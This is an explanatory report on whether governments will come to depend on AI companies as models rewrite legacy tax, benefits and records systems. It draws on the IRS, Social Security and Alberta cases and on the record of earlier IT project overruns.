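# Government dependence on AI companies when critical public software is machine-written

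## Old government systems and how AI rewrites them

Governments run many of their largest services on software that is decades old, some of it from the 1960s. These programs record tax payments, work out who qualifies for a benefit and keep public registers. They are expensive to change because few people still know the languages and fewer know the particular programs. AI companies now sell tools that read such programs, document them and rewrite them in current languages, and public agencies have begun to use them. One worry is that an agency that accepts a rewrite will come to depend on the company whose model wrote it. The opposite view is that a model that can read old code makes it easier to understand a system and to leave a supplier.

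### What counts as a legacy system

A legacy system is old software that is still in use but is costly or risky to change because of its language, hardware or documentation. Legacy systems are typically written in COBOL, a business programming language first released in 1960, and run on mainframes, which are large central computers that process records in batches.

Official definitions of a legacy system differ. In *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines it as a system that is outdated or obsolete. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, last revised in August 2026, counts a system as legacy, whatever its age, if keeping it creates a persistent and unacceptable burden or risk. Any one of seven failings is enough, including lapsed vendor support,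 an expired contract, and a shortage of people inside the organisation who know how to look after the system. A program that AI rewrote in a modern language last month would therefore count as legacy in Britain if too few of the agency's staff could maintain it.

GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), published in July, is the best inventory of the US government's legacy systems. GAO asked 24 large agencies for the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes such as age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and running cost. The 11 highest-scoring systems belong to ten agencies. GAO withholds the systems' names to avoid creating a target list, its technology director Kevin Walsh explained in the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). He did say that they handle things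 like tax processing, biometrics and the control of dams and power plants.

| Agency | Age in years | Hardware and software still supported | Legacy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | No |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No |
| Interior | 23 | No | Yes |
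| Transportation | 31 | No | Yes |
| Treasury (System 9) | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Treasury (System 10) | 51 | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No |

Eight of the 11 systems use legacy languages. GAO names the languages only for Treasury's two systems, which run on COBOL and assembly code, a low-level language tied to one family of processors. Four of the five oldest systems still have vendor support for their hardware and software, so the weak point for those agencies is staffing. GAO points to a dwindling supply of programmers for Treasury's two languages, and Walsh noted that the staff who know how to maintain old systems have often retired.

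The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80 percent of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes newer systems, so old code accounts for only part of it. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* puts the cost of running one system, System 9, at $332 million a year. The group, which campaigns on tax policy, infers that System 9 is the Business Master File, the tax agency's record of business taxpayers. The agency estimated that modernizing it would cost $549 million, while an independent assessment in April 2024 put the cost at $1.25 billion. Even the higher figure is less than four years of the current running cost, though the new system would also need upkeep.

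Governments keep old systems partly for technical reasons. The British government's guidance *Managing legacy technology* mentions systems so entangled that nobody can switch one off without interrupting another, data whose structure is uncertain, and missing documentation. Other reasons are budgets that do not cover a migration, supplier contracts that dictate when it can start, and ministers' deadlines that give other work priority. *Legacy IT Modernization with AI*, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for US agencies, adds that old government programs encode decades of statute and regulation, and that their replacements must process cases consistently enough to stand up in court. Attempts to replace old systems also tend to run long. By February 2025, US agencies had finished only three of the ten modernizations that GAO had flagged as most urgent in 2019.

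Nobody has a full list of the federal government's old systems. The Government Accountability Office thinks other systems probably need attention besides the ones it highlighted. The *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026*, a bill that three members introduced in the House in April 2026, would require each major agency to compile an inventory of its old systems within a year and a modernization plan within two. The bill authorizes no new money for either.

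### Ways of replacing old code

An agency that decides to act has roughly five options, and the industry's names for them overlap badly.

An agency can move an old COBOL program unchanged onto newer or cheaper machines, which engineers call rehosting. This is quick, but the code remains just as hard to maintain. At the other extreme, the agency can buy a commercial product, if one fits, and retire the old program.

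Three options between these change the code itself. A conversion tool can translate it more or less line by line, using fixed rules that turn each COBOL construct into, say, Java. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a converter, which keeps the old program's overall architecture. Programmers can instead restructure the code without changing what it does. Or they can work out what the old program does, write that down as a specification, and build a new program from it, which AWS calls "reimagine". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "refactor" to mean restructuring, while AWS uses it to mean the automatic conversion.

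Choosing between fixed rules and an AI model means trading accuracy against readability. *SEDCoT* (2026), a study of COBOL translation, reports that models write code about as readable as a human programmer's but are much less accurate than rule-based tools. An accurate translation that nobody can read does not solve the maintenance problem, and a readable one with mistakes is worse. Much of the procedure in the next part is meant to make translations both accurate and readable.

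An AI rewrite replaces a program with new source code written mostly by an AI model, whether the model translates the old code or works from a specification. Rule-based conversion does not count as an AI rewrite, even when the seller adds AI-written documentation.

According to the companies selling it, AI most changes the work of reading old code. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernization stalled for years because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. Anthropic has a product to sell, but MITRE, which has none, also chose to study how models extract logic from old code before it turned to generating new code.

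### The steps of a rewrite

The most detailed public descriptions of how AI rewrites old government systems come from companies that sell the tools. The companies describe how a rewrite should go, and they agree closely on the order of the steps.

Rewriting an old system with AI begins with an inventory of its parts. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) uses the example of a COBOL system for investment portfolios. Codex, the company's coding agent, is a model that can read files, run programs and edit code. The engineers first pick one bounded piece of the system, a daily reporting run. Codex then lists the programs involved, the scripts that launch them and the files they read and write, and draws the flow of data between them. Some links are hard to find this way, because two programs that never call each other may still be connected if one reads a file that the other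 writes. Engineers also have to confirm which jobs run in production and who owns them, which the code alone cannot show.

The next step is to extract the business rules, the conditions and calculations that carry out a policy. In an example from AWS, when a user selects the monthly report, the program sets the start date to the first of the current month. It finds the end date by adding one to the month, moving to January of the next year if the result exceeds 12, and subtracting a day. The tool gives this rule an identifying number and a testable statement of what should happen. Implicit rules are more dangerous than ones like this, which are plain in the code. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecoms case in which a translated program compiled without errors but silently dropped a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts.

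Ahmed and Galib built a system that writes such rules out in a form people can inspect before any model writes new code. On eight invented test cases, it recovered 92.3 percent of the rules in the reference list, but the new programs behaved as specified in only about 23 percent of the checks on average. Both figures come from a small, now old model, and stronger models did better with a single prompt than with the full system, so the scores themselves mean little today. The gap between them still shows that a correct list of rules does not guarantee a program that follows them.

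A human has to decide whether the list itself is correct. MITRE found in 2025 that automatic scores for model-written descriptions of old code did not match human experts' judgments, and it recommended close supervision for critical systems. Models have improved a great deal since, but AWS still tells customers to have an architect or an expert on the application check the specification before generating any code, because errors in it carry through into the program.

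The team then writes tests from the old program's behaviour, feeding the same input to both programs and comparing the files, tables and logs that come out. In a guide based on its own large migrations, Anthropic advises checking that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy. SEDCoT finds inputs worth trying through symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for the values that send the program down each of its branches.

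The model generates code only at this stage. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes IBM's tool, which first proposes a Java design for the entire program. Developers then ask it to translate one COBOL paragraph (a named block of statements) at a time, and the model receives a table that maps old variables to new ones. OpenAI has Codex add comments that point back to the original paragraphs, and AWS tags each rule in the new code with the rule's number.

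The model then repairs the code in a loop. It receives the test failures and proposes a change, and the tests run again. Anthropic's engineers avoid patching the output by hand. When the same mistake keeps turning up, they amend the written rules that guide the translation and regenerate the affected files. One engineer used this method to move Bun, a widely used JavaScript toolkit, from one programming language to another. The job produced a million lines in under two weeks and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The new version passed the whole existing test suite before it was merged, and 19 faults surfaced afterwards, all since fixed. Bun was a favorable case because it had a large test suite and its co-founder ran the job, whereas an agency whose COBOL programmers have retired has nobody comparable to ask.

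Human review and cutover come last. Staff read the code, try it with real users and decide whether the tests are sufficient. A careful cutover includes parallel running, in which live cases go through both systems and staff compare the results. The new system then takes over and the agency turns off the old one. Walsh stresses turning off the old system because the agency otherwise has to maintain both.

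### What the institution holds at the end

An AI rewrite mainly produces source code in an ordinary language such as Java or Python, along with tests. It should also produce a good deal of documentation. OpenAI's example produces a plan, an overview of the old system, a design, a validation document and templates for the next piece. Its first draft of the new code has no way to start the program, so more work is needed after the guide ends. According to AWS's *Transformation of mainframe applications*, Amazon's tool gives the customer a requirements file for each business function and a file that traces every requirement back to the rule it came from. A worklog records what the tool did, what it asked of people and how they answered.

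Prompts can also be part of what an agency receives. Anthropic's coding tool keeps standing instructions and reusable prompts as text files in the project folder, and an agency can keep them like any other file. If engineers always regenerate code from a rulebook instead of patching the code, the rulebook matters nearly as much as the code, and an agency that receives only the code cannot repeat the process that made it. If an integrator, the contractor that builds or runs the system, did the work, the contract determines which of these files the agency gets.

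### Two kinds of dependence

An institution depends on a supplier if it could not do something it must do without that supplier. Software can create two kinds of dependence. Under run-time dependence, the system stops working if the supplier's service stops. Under maintenance dependence, the system keeps running without the supplier, but the institution can no longer change or repair it. An agency with maintenance dependence may not notice the problem for months, until the legislature changes a tax rate and the software needs updating.

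A program rewritten by AI need not depend on the company that made the model in order to run. It compiles and runs like one written by people, and it calls an AI service only if its designers add that call. It may still depend on other companies. AWS bundles the applications it converts with a runtime, a supporting layer of software that they need in order to run, and the AWS recipe for new programs includes scripts that set them up on Amazon's cloud. These create dependence on a tool maker and a cloud provider, whichever model wrote the code.

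Maintenance dependence is the harder matter, and most of the argument about AI companies and public software concerns it. The argument has four premises:

1. Models from a few companies will write the core code of the state, as agencies replace their legacy systems.
2. Having those models write the code raises the cost of leaving the company that supplies them.
3. It also lowers the staff's understanding of the systems they run.
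4. It weakens audit, because independent examiners find it harder to establish what the software does, why, and who answers for it.

The conclusion is that governments will come to depend on a handful of AI companies for software they cannot do without.

Without premise 1, governments would not depend on a handful of companies, but premises 3 and 4 could hold even if a hundred firms made the models, since they concern the code and the people who work with it. Premise 3 also supports premise 2, because staff who do not understand a system will struggle to move it. Opponents accept that models will write the code but dispute the other three premises, arguing that a model that can write a tax system can also explain one, check it, or port it to a rival's tools.

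Claims that an AI rewrite "raises", "lowers" or "weakens" something also depend on the baseline. The baseline could be a well-documented rewrite by human programmers or what many agencies have now, a COBOL program whose authors have retired.

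## What governments have done with AI on their core software

The first premise is that models from a few companies will write the core code of the state. Governments have announced many AI projects on old systems, but the announcements often don't distinguish between scanning old code for faults, documenting it, translating it into another programming language, and writing a new program. Only translating and writing put a model's code into the system, and they don't create a dependence until people rely on the result.

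The two biggest candidates for AI work in the United States are the systems that record income tax and pay pensions. The Canadian province of Alberta has gone furthest in using AI on its core software.

### The tax agency's Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the account of every individual taxpayer in the Individual Master File, whose assembly programs have run since 1963. Hundreds of other IRS applications use its data. The IRS chartered its current replacement programme in 2009, and it first tried to translate the code with software well before generative AI.

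*The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, describes the agency's effort to rewrite part of its Individual Master File in Java. The file holds about 961,000 lines of code. The IRS concentrated on two processing runs that contain most of the tax logic, about 146,000 active lines, and named their replacement the Individual Tax Processing Engine.

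No product on the market could turn this assembly code into Java, so in 2014 the IRS began building its own, the Auto-Translator Tool, which converted code by fixed rules. The tool scanned the source and identified how the old program laid out its data in memory. It then identified recurring patterns in the logic, wrote them in an intermediate notation and turned them into Java. A byte-for-byte comparison checked that the Java gave the same output as the original.

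The tool did poorly in three assessments. MITRE concluded in October 2015 that it would not perform well enough to meet the schedule, that it copied the old program's structure into needlessly complex Java that nobody could maintain, and that it did not adequately capture the business rules. An internal review in December 2016 found the Java more complex than the assembly code it replaced. Developers would also still have had to learn IBM mainframe architecture, and avoiding this was one of the main reasons for moving to Java. In July 2017 the consultancy Deloitte advised the IRS to keep the translated code out of production and use it only as an input. The IRS took the advice that September.

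From then on, teams of people wrote the engine, starting from real events in a taxpayer's account, such as an assessment, a payment or an adjustment. They found the old code that handled each event, then designed, wrote and tested replacements one piece at a time. They also worked from the translator's output, though TIGTA gives no figure for how much of it they used. When TIGTA looked for a better method, it found one private company that had converted assembly code to Java, in a project of 10,000 lines.

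The teams missed their speed targets in seven successive ten-week periods, and the IRS had to approve 40 more people. A large tax law passed in 2017 changed the old code while the teams were converting it, which added five months, and a government shutdown added another five. TIGTA examined 58 of the new Java files and found some longer than 2,000 lines, with opening comments missing or incomplete. The IRS replied that these lapses did not affect the quality of the code but conceded that they could make later maintenance inefficient. The realistic comparison for an AI rewrite is code like this, which people wrote under deadline and which has its own faults.

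Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* that the agency was running the engine in parallel with the old system by May 2024. To get that far, the IRS also had to standardize its data, down to whether a Social Security number contains dashes. The IRS told Government Executive that it put the engine into production in 2025 (*IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech*, April 2026).

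That was about nine years after the IRS chartered the engine project. The agency had planned to finish development by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, and neither TIGTA nor the IRS credits a generative model with any of the engine's code. The conversion of the most important American tax program to leave assembly language so far is therefore evidence about how human programmers do this work.

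More than 800,000 lines of the Individual Master File lie outside the two runs the engine covers. A follow-on project is meant to move taxpayer accounts from batch to real-time processing, but TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) found that by December 2024 the IRS had only started developing the first component. The agency's target for retiring the old file was fiscal year 2028.

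In 2025, a few months after President Trump returned to office, the IRS paused its modernization work to reconsider its strategy. Its leaders wanted to rely more on generative AI to convert old code, and they set a goal of finishing most of the modernization within two years. They had already disbanded the office that oversaw the earlier plan. That spring they also stopped an in-house project to digitize paper returns and other documents, on which the IRS had spent $61 million, and turned to contractors instead. That decision did not involve old code, but it shows that the new leadership leaned toward outside suppliers over its own staff.

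More than a year after the pause, the IRS had not given GAO the details of its new plan. David Hinchman, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, complained in April 2026 that the agency had published very little about it, and he could not tell how it related to the old plan or which projects were continuing. One IRS employee told Government Executive that staff used to have access to detailed IT plans and now got only abstract ones. The agency was by then short of 31 percent of its IT staff, and another employee said that leaders were pushing AI on a workforce that did not yet have suitable tools.

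That last complaint is about what the IRS had given its staff, and is little evidence of what the models could do. Models write more maintainable Java than the 2014 translator, whose output MITRE criticized as Java that nobody could maintain. The plan may well be sound, but the IRS has not said publicly which code it means to convert, with whose model, or how much it has converted. In October 2026 its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more output from the same number of employees (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

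### Social Security's COBOL

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to nearly 70 million Americans a month. In 2016 its inspector general's office testified that the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, a figure people still cite, and millions more lines in other languages. In October 2017 the agency started a five-year plan to replace its core systems, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024). The five years ended in 2022, and the agency updated its modernization plan again in 2024.

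In March 2025, *Wired* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had a much faster plan to move the code out of COBOL within months, according to a summary by SiliconANGLE (2025). In April, Insurance Journal (2025) reported a slower version, in which the agency would use AI to help upgrade the code over three years for about $1 billion. Its source was one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, and the agency did not respond to requests for comment.

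Sixty million lines is about 400 times as much code as the tax logic that the IRS spent nine years converting. The coding should go faster than it did at the IRS, because COBOL is much easier to read than assembly code and models write far faster than people. But new laws and hiring delays would hold up an AI rewrite too, so the IRS's pace is a better guide to the rest of the work.

The reported $1 billion budget suggests that whoever drew it up expected most of the money to go on people, testing and running two systems at once. Anthropic's migration of the Bun toolkit cost about $165,000 in model use for a million lines. At that rate, 60 million lines would cost about $10 million. Bun was a favourable case, and the true figure for old benefits code could be many times higher, but it would still be a small part of the budget.

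Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden saw the "months" version as reckless. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2025) released in June, they calculated that an error in even 0.1 percent of payments could interrupt benefits for almost 70,000 people. They asked the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, whether staff were following the agency's own plan or one that DOGE had drawn up, and how many of the people working on the upgrade had any training in COBOL. The letter is good evidence of the risks, but the senators opposed the administration and knew about the plan from the press, so it is poor evidence of what the agency was doing.

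Little more was heard of the rewrite after that. beSpacific's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* excerpts a later investigation that drew on interviews with more than 35 current or recently departed officials and staff. They said DOGE missed an opportunity to modernize the agency's old software and went after quick wins instead.

In its *FY27 President's Budget Overview*, from April 2026, the Social Security Administration requests $1.9 billion for IT. None of the priorities it lists is a conversion of the agency's COBOL code, though modernizing the way it issues Social Security numbers could well involve rewriting some of that code. The listed projects include $15.5 million for online accounts and a mobile app, $19.4 million for services around Social Security cards, and $13.5 million for an appointment calendar. About two-thirds of the agency's non-staff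 IT spending goes to keeping existing data centres, networks and phone systems running. In GovCIO Media's *SSA cuts wait times claims backlog through tech modernization*, officials credit modernization with shorter waits, smaller backlogs and more automation, all improvements to the service around the old programs.

As of late 2026, the only public evidence of the largest AI rewrite proposed for a public benefits system is two press reports from the spring of 2025. The Social Security Administration may be doing more than it has announced. Its commissioner, Bisignano, now also holds the new post of chief executive of the IRS, so he leads both of the American agencies where an AI rewrite would matter most.

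### Alberta's cancelled procurement

Alberta has published much more than either American agency and has working software. Its Ministry of Infrastructure needed to replace an ageing register of about 4,000 government properties, worth some 12 billion Canadian dollars, and the ageing spreadsheets and shared sites it used to track the budgets of more than 500 construction projects. Three attempts to replace them had failed since 2016.

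In *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks.”*, the province's technology minister, Nate Glubish, writes that thirteen companies bid for the work and four large consulting firms were shortlisted. The expected bill was $54 million over four years for the property register alone. The senior officials of the two ministries cancelled the procurement, and in June 2025 a small team of public servants began building both systems under the name PRISM.

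Infrastructure employees had recorded more than 50 hours of video of themselves using the old systems. The team fed the frames to Google's Gemini, which turned them into requirements, descriptions of how users move through each task, and data models. This took minutes and cost about one cent an image. The team also used AI to research old code, draft designs, build prototypes (sometimes within hours) and do routine programming. It used Claude, Copilot and Gemini, so it had access to models from more than one company, which is relevant to lock-in.

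People decided what to build, worked out with Infrastructure staff how the ministry operates, released changes every two weeks, and wrote by hand the code that the models could not. Glubish says that AI did not build the systems by itself, and the project's leader, Cohen McLeod, says that AI speeds up development "but not on everything".

Glubish says that both systems are live and that 643 employees use them. *Alberta wants to be a model for government AI* (Murad Hemmadi, 2026), a report for the Canadian news site The Logic, also describes the new system as running.

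Published figures for the cost do not agree:

| Account | Original quote | Cost of the in-house build |
|---|---|---|
| Glubish | $54 million, four years | $858,000 spent after ten months; about $2.64 million estimated in total |
| Hemmadi | $52 million, three years | $2.5 million over ten months |
| Public Digital's *Seven years to an overnight success* (2026) | $54 million, four years | About 5 percent of the original cost, in ten months |

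The minister's version is the most detailed and explains the others. Five percent of $54 million is $2.7 million, which is close to his estimate for the finished systems. The other two accounts seem to give that estimate as the cost of the first ten months. At the team's stated rate of $118,000 a month, spending the remaining $1.8 million would take about 15 more months, into the middle of 2027, so the final cost is still a forecast.

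The saving is also less certain than the headline figure of 95 percent suggests. Glubish compares a bidder's price, which includes a margin for vague requirements, with a running total for an in-house team. He does not say whose salaries that total includes, though he thanks 16 people from Infrastructure and eight from his own ministry. Even if the true cost were three times his estimate, the province would have two systems for about a seventh of the price it was offered for one.

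It is harder to say how much of the result was due to AI. Glubish told Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments, that the project took seven years of investment in political support and in-house skills. A government that had spent those years outsourcing its technical work might not get the same result with the same models. A strong in-house team might also have beaten the consultants' price without AI, though surely not by as much.

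PRISM is only a partial test of the first premise. Glubish does not say what share of the code the models wrote. The team also built new software from recordings of the old system in use, which is a different task from translating the logic of a tax or pension program. A one-day failure of the property register would inconvenience its 643 users but would not stop anyone's benefit payment.

### Scanning and patching

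Alberta's other project covers far more code. Glubish's ministry runs about 1,280 applications for all 27 provincial ministries, and most of the applications had never had a systematic security review. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that around 50 agents built on the company's Claude models reviewed 466 million lines in about 20 hours. The ministry's team estimates that the same review would take around 6.5 years by ordinary means.

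The scan was fast because a rules engine first searched each repository for known patterns, and the model then reviewed what the engine had flagged. To read all the code, each agent would have had to cover about 130 lines a second without a pause. The model cited the file and line of each finding so that developers could check it. The scan also looked for gaps in documentation and weak points in how the ministry deploys its software. Anthropic reports that it found problems that conventional scanners had missed. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026) describes the result as the province's "first complete picture" of the health and security of its systems. A rewrite would need an explanation of what the 466 million lines do, and the scan fell far short of that.

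When the scan found a vulnerability, Claude could often also write a fix, test it and build the new version. If a system had no tests, Claude wrote them first. If the old code was too outdated to patch efficiently, Claude rebuilt the program in a newer language, in some cases within four or five days. One program rebuilt that quickly was a subsidy programme's portal, which programmers had taken five months to write in Java some 25 years earlier. Alberta's engineers reviewed and approved every patch before it shipped.

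Of the publicly documented cases, the subsidy portal comes closest to an AI rewrite of a benefits system. Anthropic does not say how many systems Claude rebuilt, or whether the public now uses the rebuilt portal. The two main sources are Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the project looking successful, and the provincial government, which is proud of it. The province has published 21 technical papers and released the code of its tools, which outsiders can examine.

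Alberta also plans to have Claude analyse one ministry's 185 old applications and consolidate them into 16 new ones. Hemmadi reports the province's estimate that repairing all its systems would normally cost about $2 billion and take a century, and that its tools can do it in four years for 5 percent of that cost. Those are forecasts, and PRISM is the only project with published spending to check them against. *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government*, by the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, adds that Alberta turned thousands of pages of its standards and architecture documents into machine-readable constraints and built them into its automated process for delivering new software. If that works, agents would have to follow the province's rules whichever application they were writing.

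In June 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced that two state agencies were working together to use Claude for cyber defence, including scanning code, sorting the findings by urgency and patching. The state also used Claude in developing Poppy, a new AI assistant for its own employees that does not replace an old system of record.

Patching gets less attention than rewriting, but it could also make critical government software machine-written, only more slowly. An agency that would never approve an AI rewrite of its payment system may approve a hundred small AI fixes a month, each sensible and reviewed. After a few years, a model would have written much of the system's code without anyone having decided to replace it.

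### How many critical systems run on AI-written code

A system counts here as machine-written critical public software if it is in production, an AI model wrote most of its source code, and its failure would stop a government from collecting taxes, paying benefits or keeping essential records.

| System | What AI did | Model supplier | In production | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax processing engine | No known use of generative AI; people wrote it, with a rule-based translator's output as an input | None | Yes, since 2025 | IRS; TIGTA on how the IRS built it |
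| Remaining old IRS code | Planned conversion | Not named | No evidence | IRS leaders, through Government Executive |
| Social Security COBOL | Reported plan to help upgrade it | Not named | No evidence | One unnamed source, in Insurance Journal |
| Alberta PRISM | Requirements, prototypes and routine code | Google, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes, 643 users | Glubish; Hemmadi |
| Alberta subsidy portal | Rebuilt it | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic |
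| Alberta's other systems | Scanned and patched them | Anthropic | Patches, yes | Anthropic; Government of Alberta |
| California state systems | Scanning and patching | Anthropic | Under way | Governor of California |

The public record does not show that any of these programmes has put critical, mostly machine-written software into production. The IRS engine is critical and in production, but people wrote it. PRISM is in production, but it is not critical in the sense used here, and it is unclear whether models wrote most of it. The subsidy portal might qualify if it is live and people depend on its payments.

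The true number could be higher, because the count covers only a few North American programmes. Agencies seldom publish who or what wrote their code, and a contractor could use a model for most of a project without the public knowing. The IRS has not even told GAO what it plans to convert.

The first premise is therefore a forecast, though a fairly well-supported one. Leaders at the IRS want to use generative AI on its old code, Alberta has a four-year programme covering nearly everything it runs, and the cost of producing code has fallen so far that other governments will be tempted to follow. There is less evidence so far for the part of the premise about "a few companies". Every Alberta and California project covered here used Anthropic's models, but PRISM also used Google's, and the two largest American agencies have not named a supplier.

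## The record of earlier attempts to replace old systems

There is no known case yet of a critical government system written mostly by AI, so the closest evidence on how such a rewrite might go comes from governments' attempts to replace old systems without generative AI. If those projects failed because code was slow and expensive to write, AI removes the main obstacle, but if they failed for other reasons, agencies using AI will run into the same trouble.

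### How many replacements get finished

In February 2025, seven of the ten modernizations on GAO's 2019 list were still unfinished. Agencies expected to complete four within a few years and two in five years or longer, and the last had no completion date. Four of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list had also appeared in its 2019 review. One of them, a 60-year-old Defense Department system, was reportedly being modernized without a documented plan.

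GAO expects a plan to include milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what happens to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had plans with all of these elements. Five had completion dates, ranging from September 2026 to 2031.

The British government promised in its roadmap for 2022 to 2025 that each of the 72 old systems it rated highest-risk would have a repair plan, Computer Weekly reported. As that period ended, the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that 21 of them still had no money for the work. Nobody has published how many of the other 51 have been fixed. According to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, there is no comprehensive record of which systems departments have repaired or switched off.

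The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on government IT, estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were legacy in 2024. Computer Weekly reported that DSIT does not know how many legacy systems exist across all of government. In May 2026 it told the committee that it could not rank them. Its 2024 data left out the health service, the police and local councils, and its severity scores were a poor match for actual inefficiency, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

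The American government also has a central fund for replacing old systems, which Congress created in 2017. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) gives results up to June 2025. By then the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, and agencies had cancelled seven of them. Twenty-four projects expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but 98 percent of those savings were not due until fiscal year 2027 or later. The projects had so far saved $13.5 million.

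The few finished projects are more telling. Of the six that had promised savings, four missed their targets or were on course to miss them. Officials blamed dropped functions and higher migration costs than expected. A project can miss its savings target and still produce a working system, so the fund's record is mediocre but not disastrous.

### How far IT projects overrun

Sellers of modernization tools often quote a single failure rate for projects that replace old systems, commonly 70 percent or more. There is better evidence than these figures, which seldom come with a sample or a definition of failure and so usually can't be checked.

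*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects. Public agencies ran 92 percent of them, and the average project cost $167 million. The average overrun was 27 percent, which a prudent manager could plan for. But a sixth of the projects cost, on average, three times their budgets and took almost 70 percent longer than scheduled.

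A larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), confirmed the pattern. It covered 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US federal agencies, and had both estimated and final costs for 4,677. The median project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But a minority went so far over budget that projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. The public-sector average was 2.1 times.

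The overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, about one in ten of the sample, the number at any cost ratio x is proportional to x to the power −2.3, so the probability that one of them exceeds x times its budget is (x/2) to the power −1.3. A project that has doubled its budget therefore has about a 41 percent chance of passing four times the budget and a 12 percent chance of passing ten times. The actual projects beyond ten times budget did even worse than the formula predicts.

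Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part forces changes in its neighbours, and those changes can force others. In a computer simulation, such chain reactions produced the same sort of distribution. Old government systems are often entangled in this way, which would put them at particular risk.

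Projects run late more often than they overspend. In the public-sector data behind *Overspend?* (2013), the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned.

These samples cover all kinds of IT projects, and most were much smaller than a tax or pension system. The median budget in the 2022 study was only $0.7 million. The study also leaves out cancelled projects, which include some of the worst failures. Overruns did not change in any statistically significant way over its 13 years, even though programming tools improved a good deal in that time. This is a reason to doubt that a better tool will fix the problem by itself, although no earlier tool cut the price of writing code nearly as much as AI has.

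### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The Virtual Case File was meant to replace the FBI's obsolete case management system and the paper files agents used with it. The main account is a 2005 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project*.

In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to put its old case system on the web, among other upgrades. After September 11 the FBI asked for an entirely new system instead and shortened the schedule. SAIC delivered a first version on time in December 2003, but the FBI rejected it because it did not work as a system and did not meet the requirements. By the end of 2004 the budget for this part of the programme had grown from $119 million to $170 million, and the FBI could not give a completion date.

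In February 2005 the FBI told a Senate subcommittee that its Virtual Case File project had probably failed and had wasted $104 million, according to Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005). The FBI scrapped the system that year. *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* reports that the FBI received 700,000 lines of code and spent $105 million on work it could not use.

The inspector general listed eight causes, starting with requirements that were poorly defined and kept changing. Others included weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and too little continuity among managers. He advised the FBI to freeze critical requirements before signing another contract.

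Of the four failures described here, AI would have changed this one the most. The FBI spent about $150 for each line of code it could not use, while model use for Anthropic's Bun migration cost about 17 cents a line. The comparison overstates AI's savings, since SAIC's bill also covered design and testing, and Bun's engineers had a working program to copy. Even so, the FBI could have seen a poor first version in weeks instead of 30 months, for a small fraction of the money, though it would still have had to work out what it wanted.

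### Queensland Health's payroll

The *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013) covers a retired judge's official inquiry into the state's replacement of its health department's payroll system. The department employed about 80,000 people under 12 industrial awards and six industrial agreements, which together created more than 200 allowances and as many as 24,000 different combinations of pay.

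In December 2007 the state hired IBM to provide common administrative systems across government, starting with the health payroll, which was due by July 2008. The state's premier, Campbell Newman (2013), told its parliament that the price for the payroll was A$6.194 million. By October 2008 IBM had raised its estimate for the whole programme from A$98 million to A$181 million, and soon afterwards the state cut the contract to the payroll alone.

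Queensland Health's new payroll system went live in March 2010, after ten aborted attempts, and many staff received the wrong pay or none. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* reports more than 35,000 payroll anomalies. The state eventually got the system working, but needed about 1,000 people to process the data for each fortnight's pay. Chesterman gives an estimated cost of A$1.2 billion over eight years.

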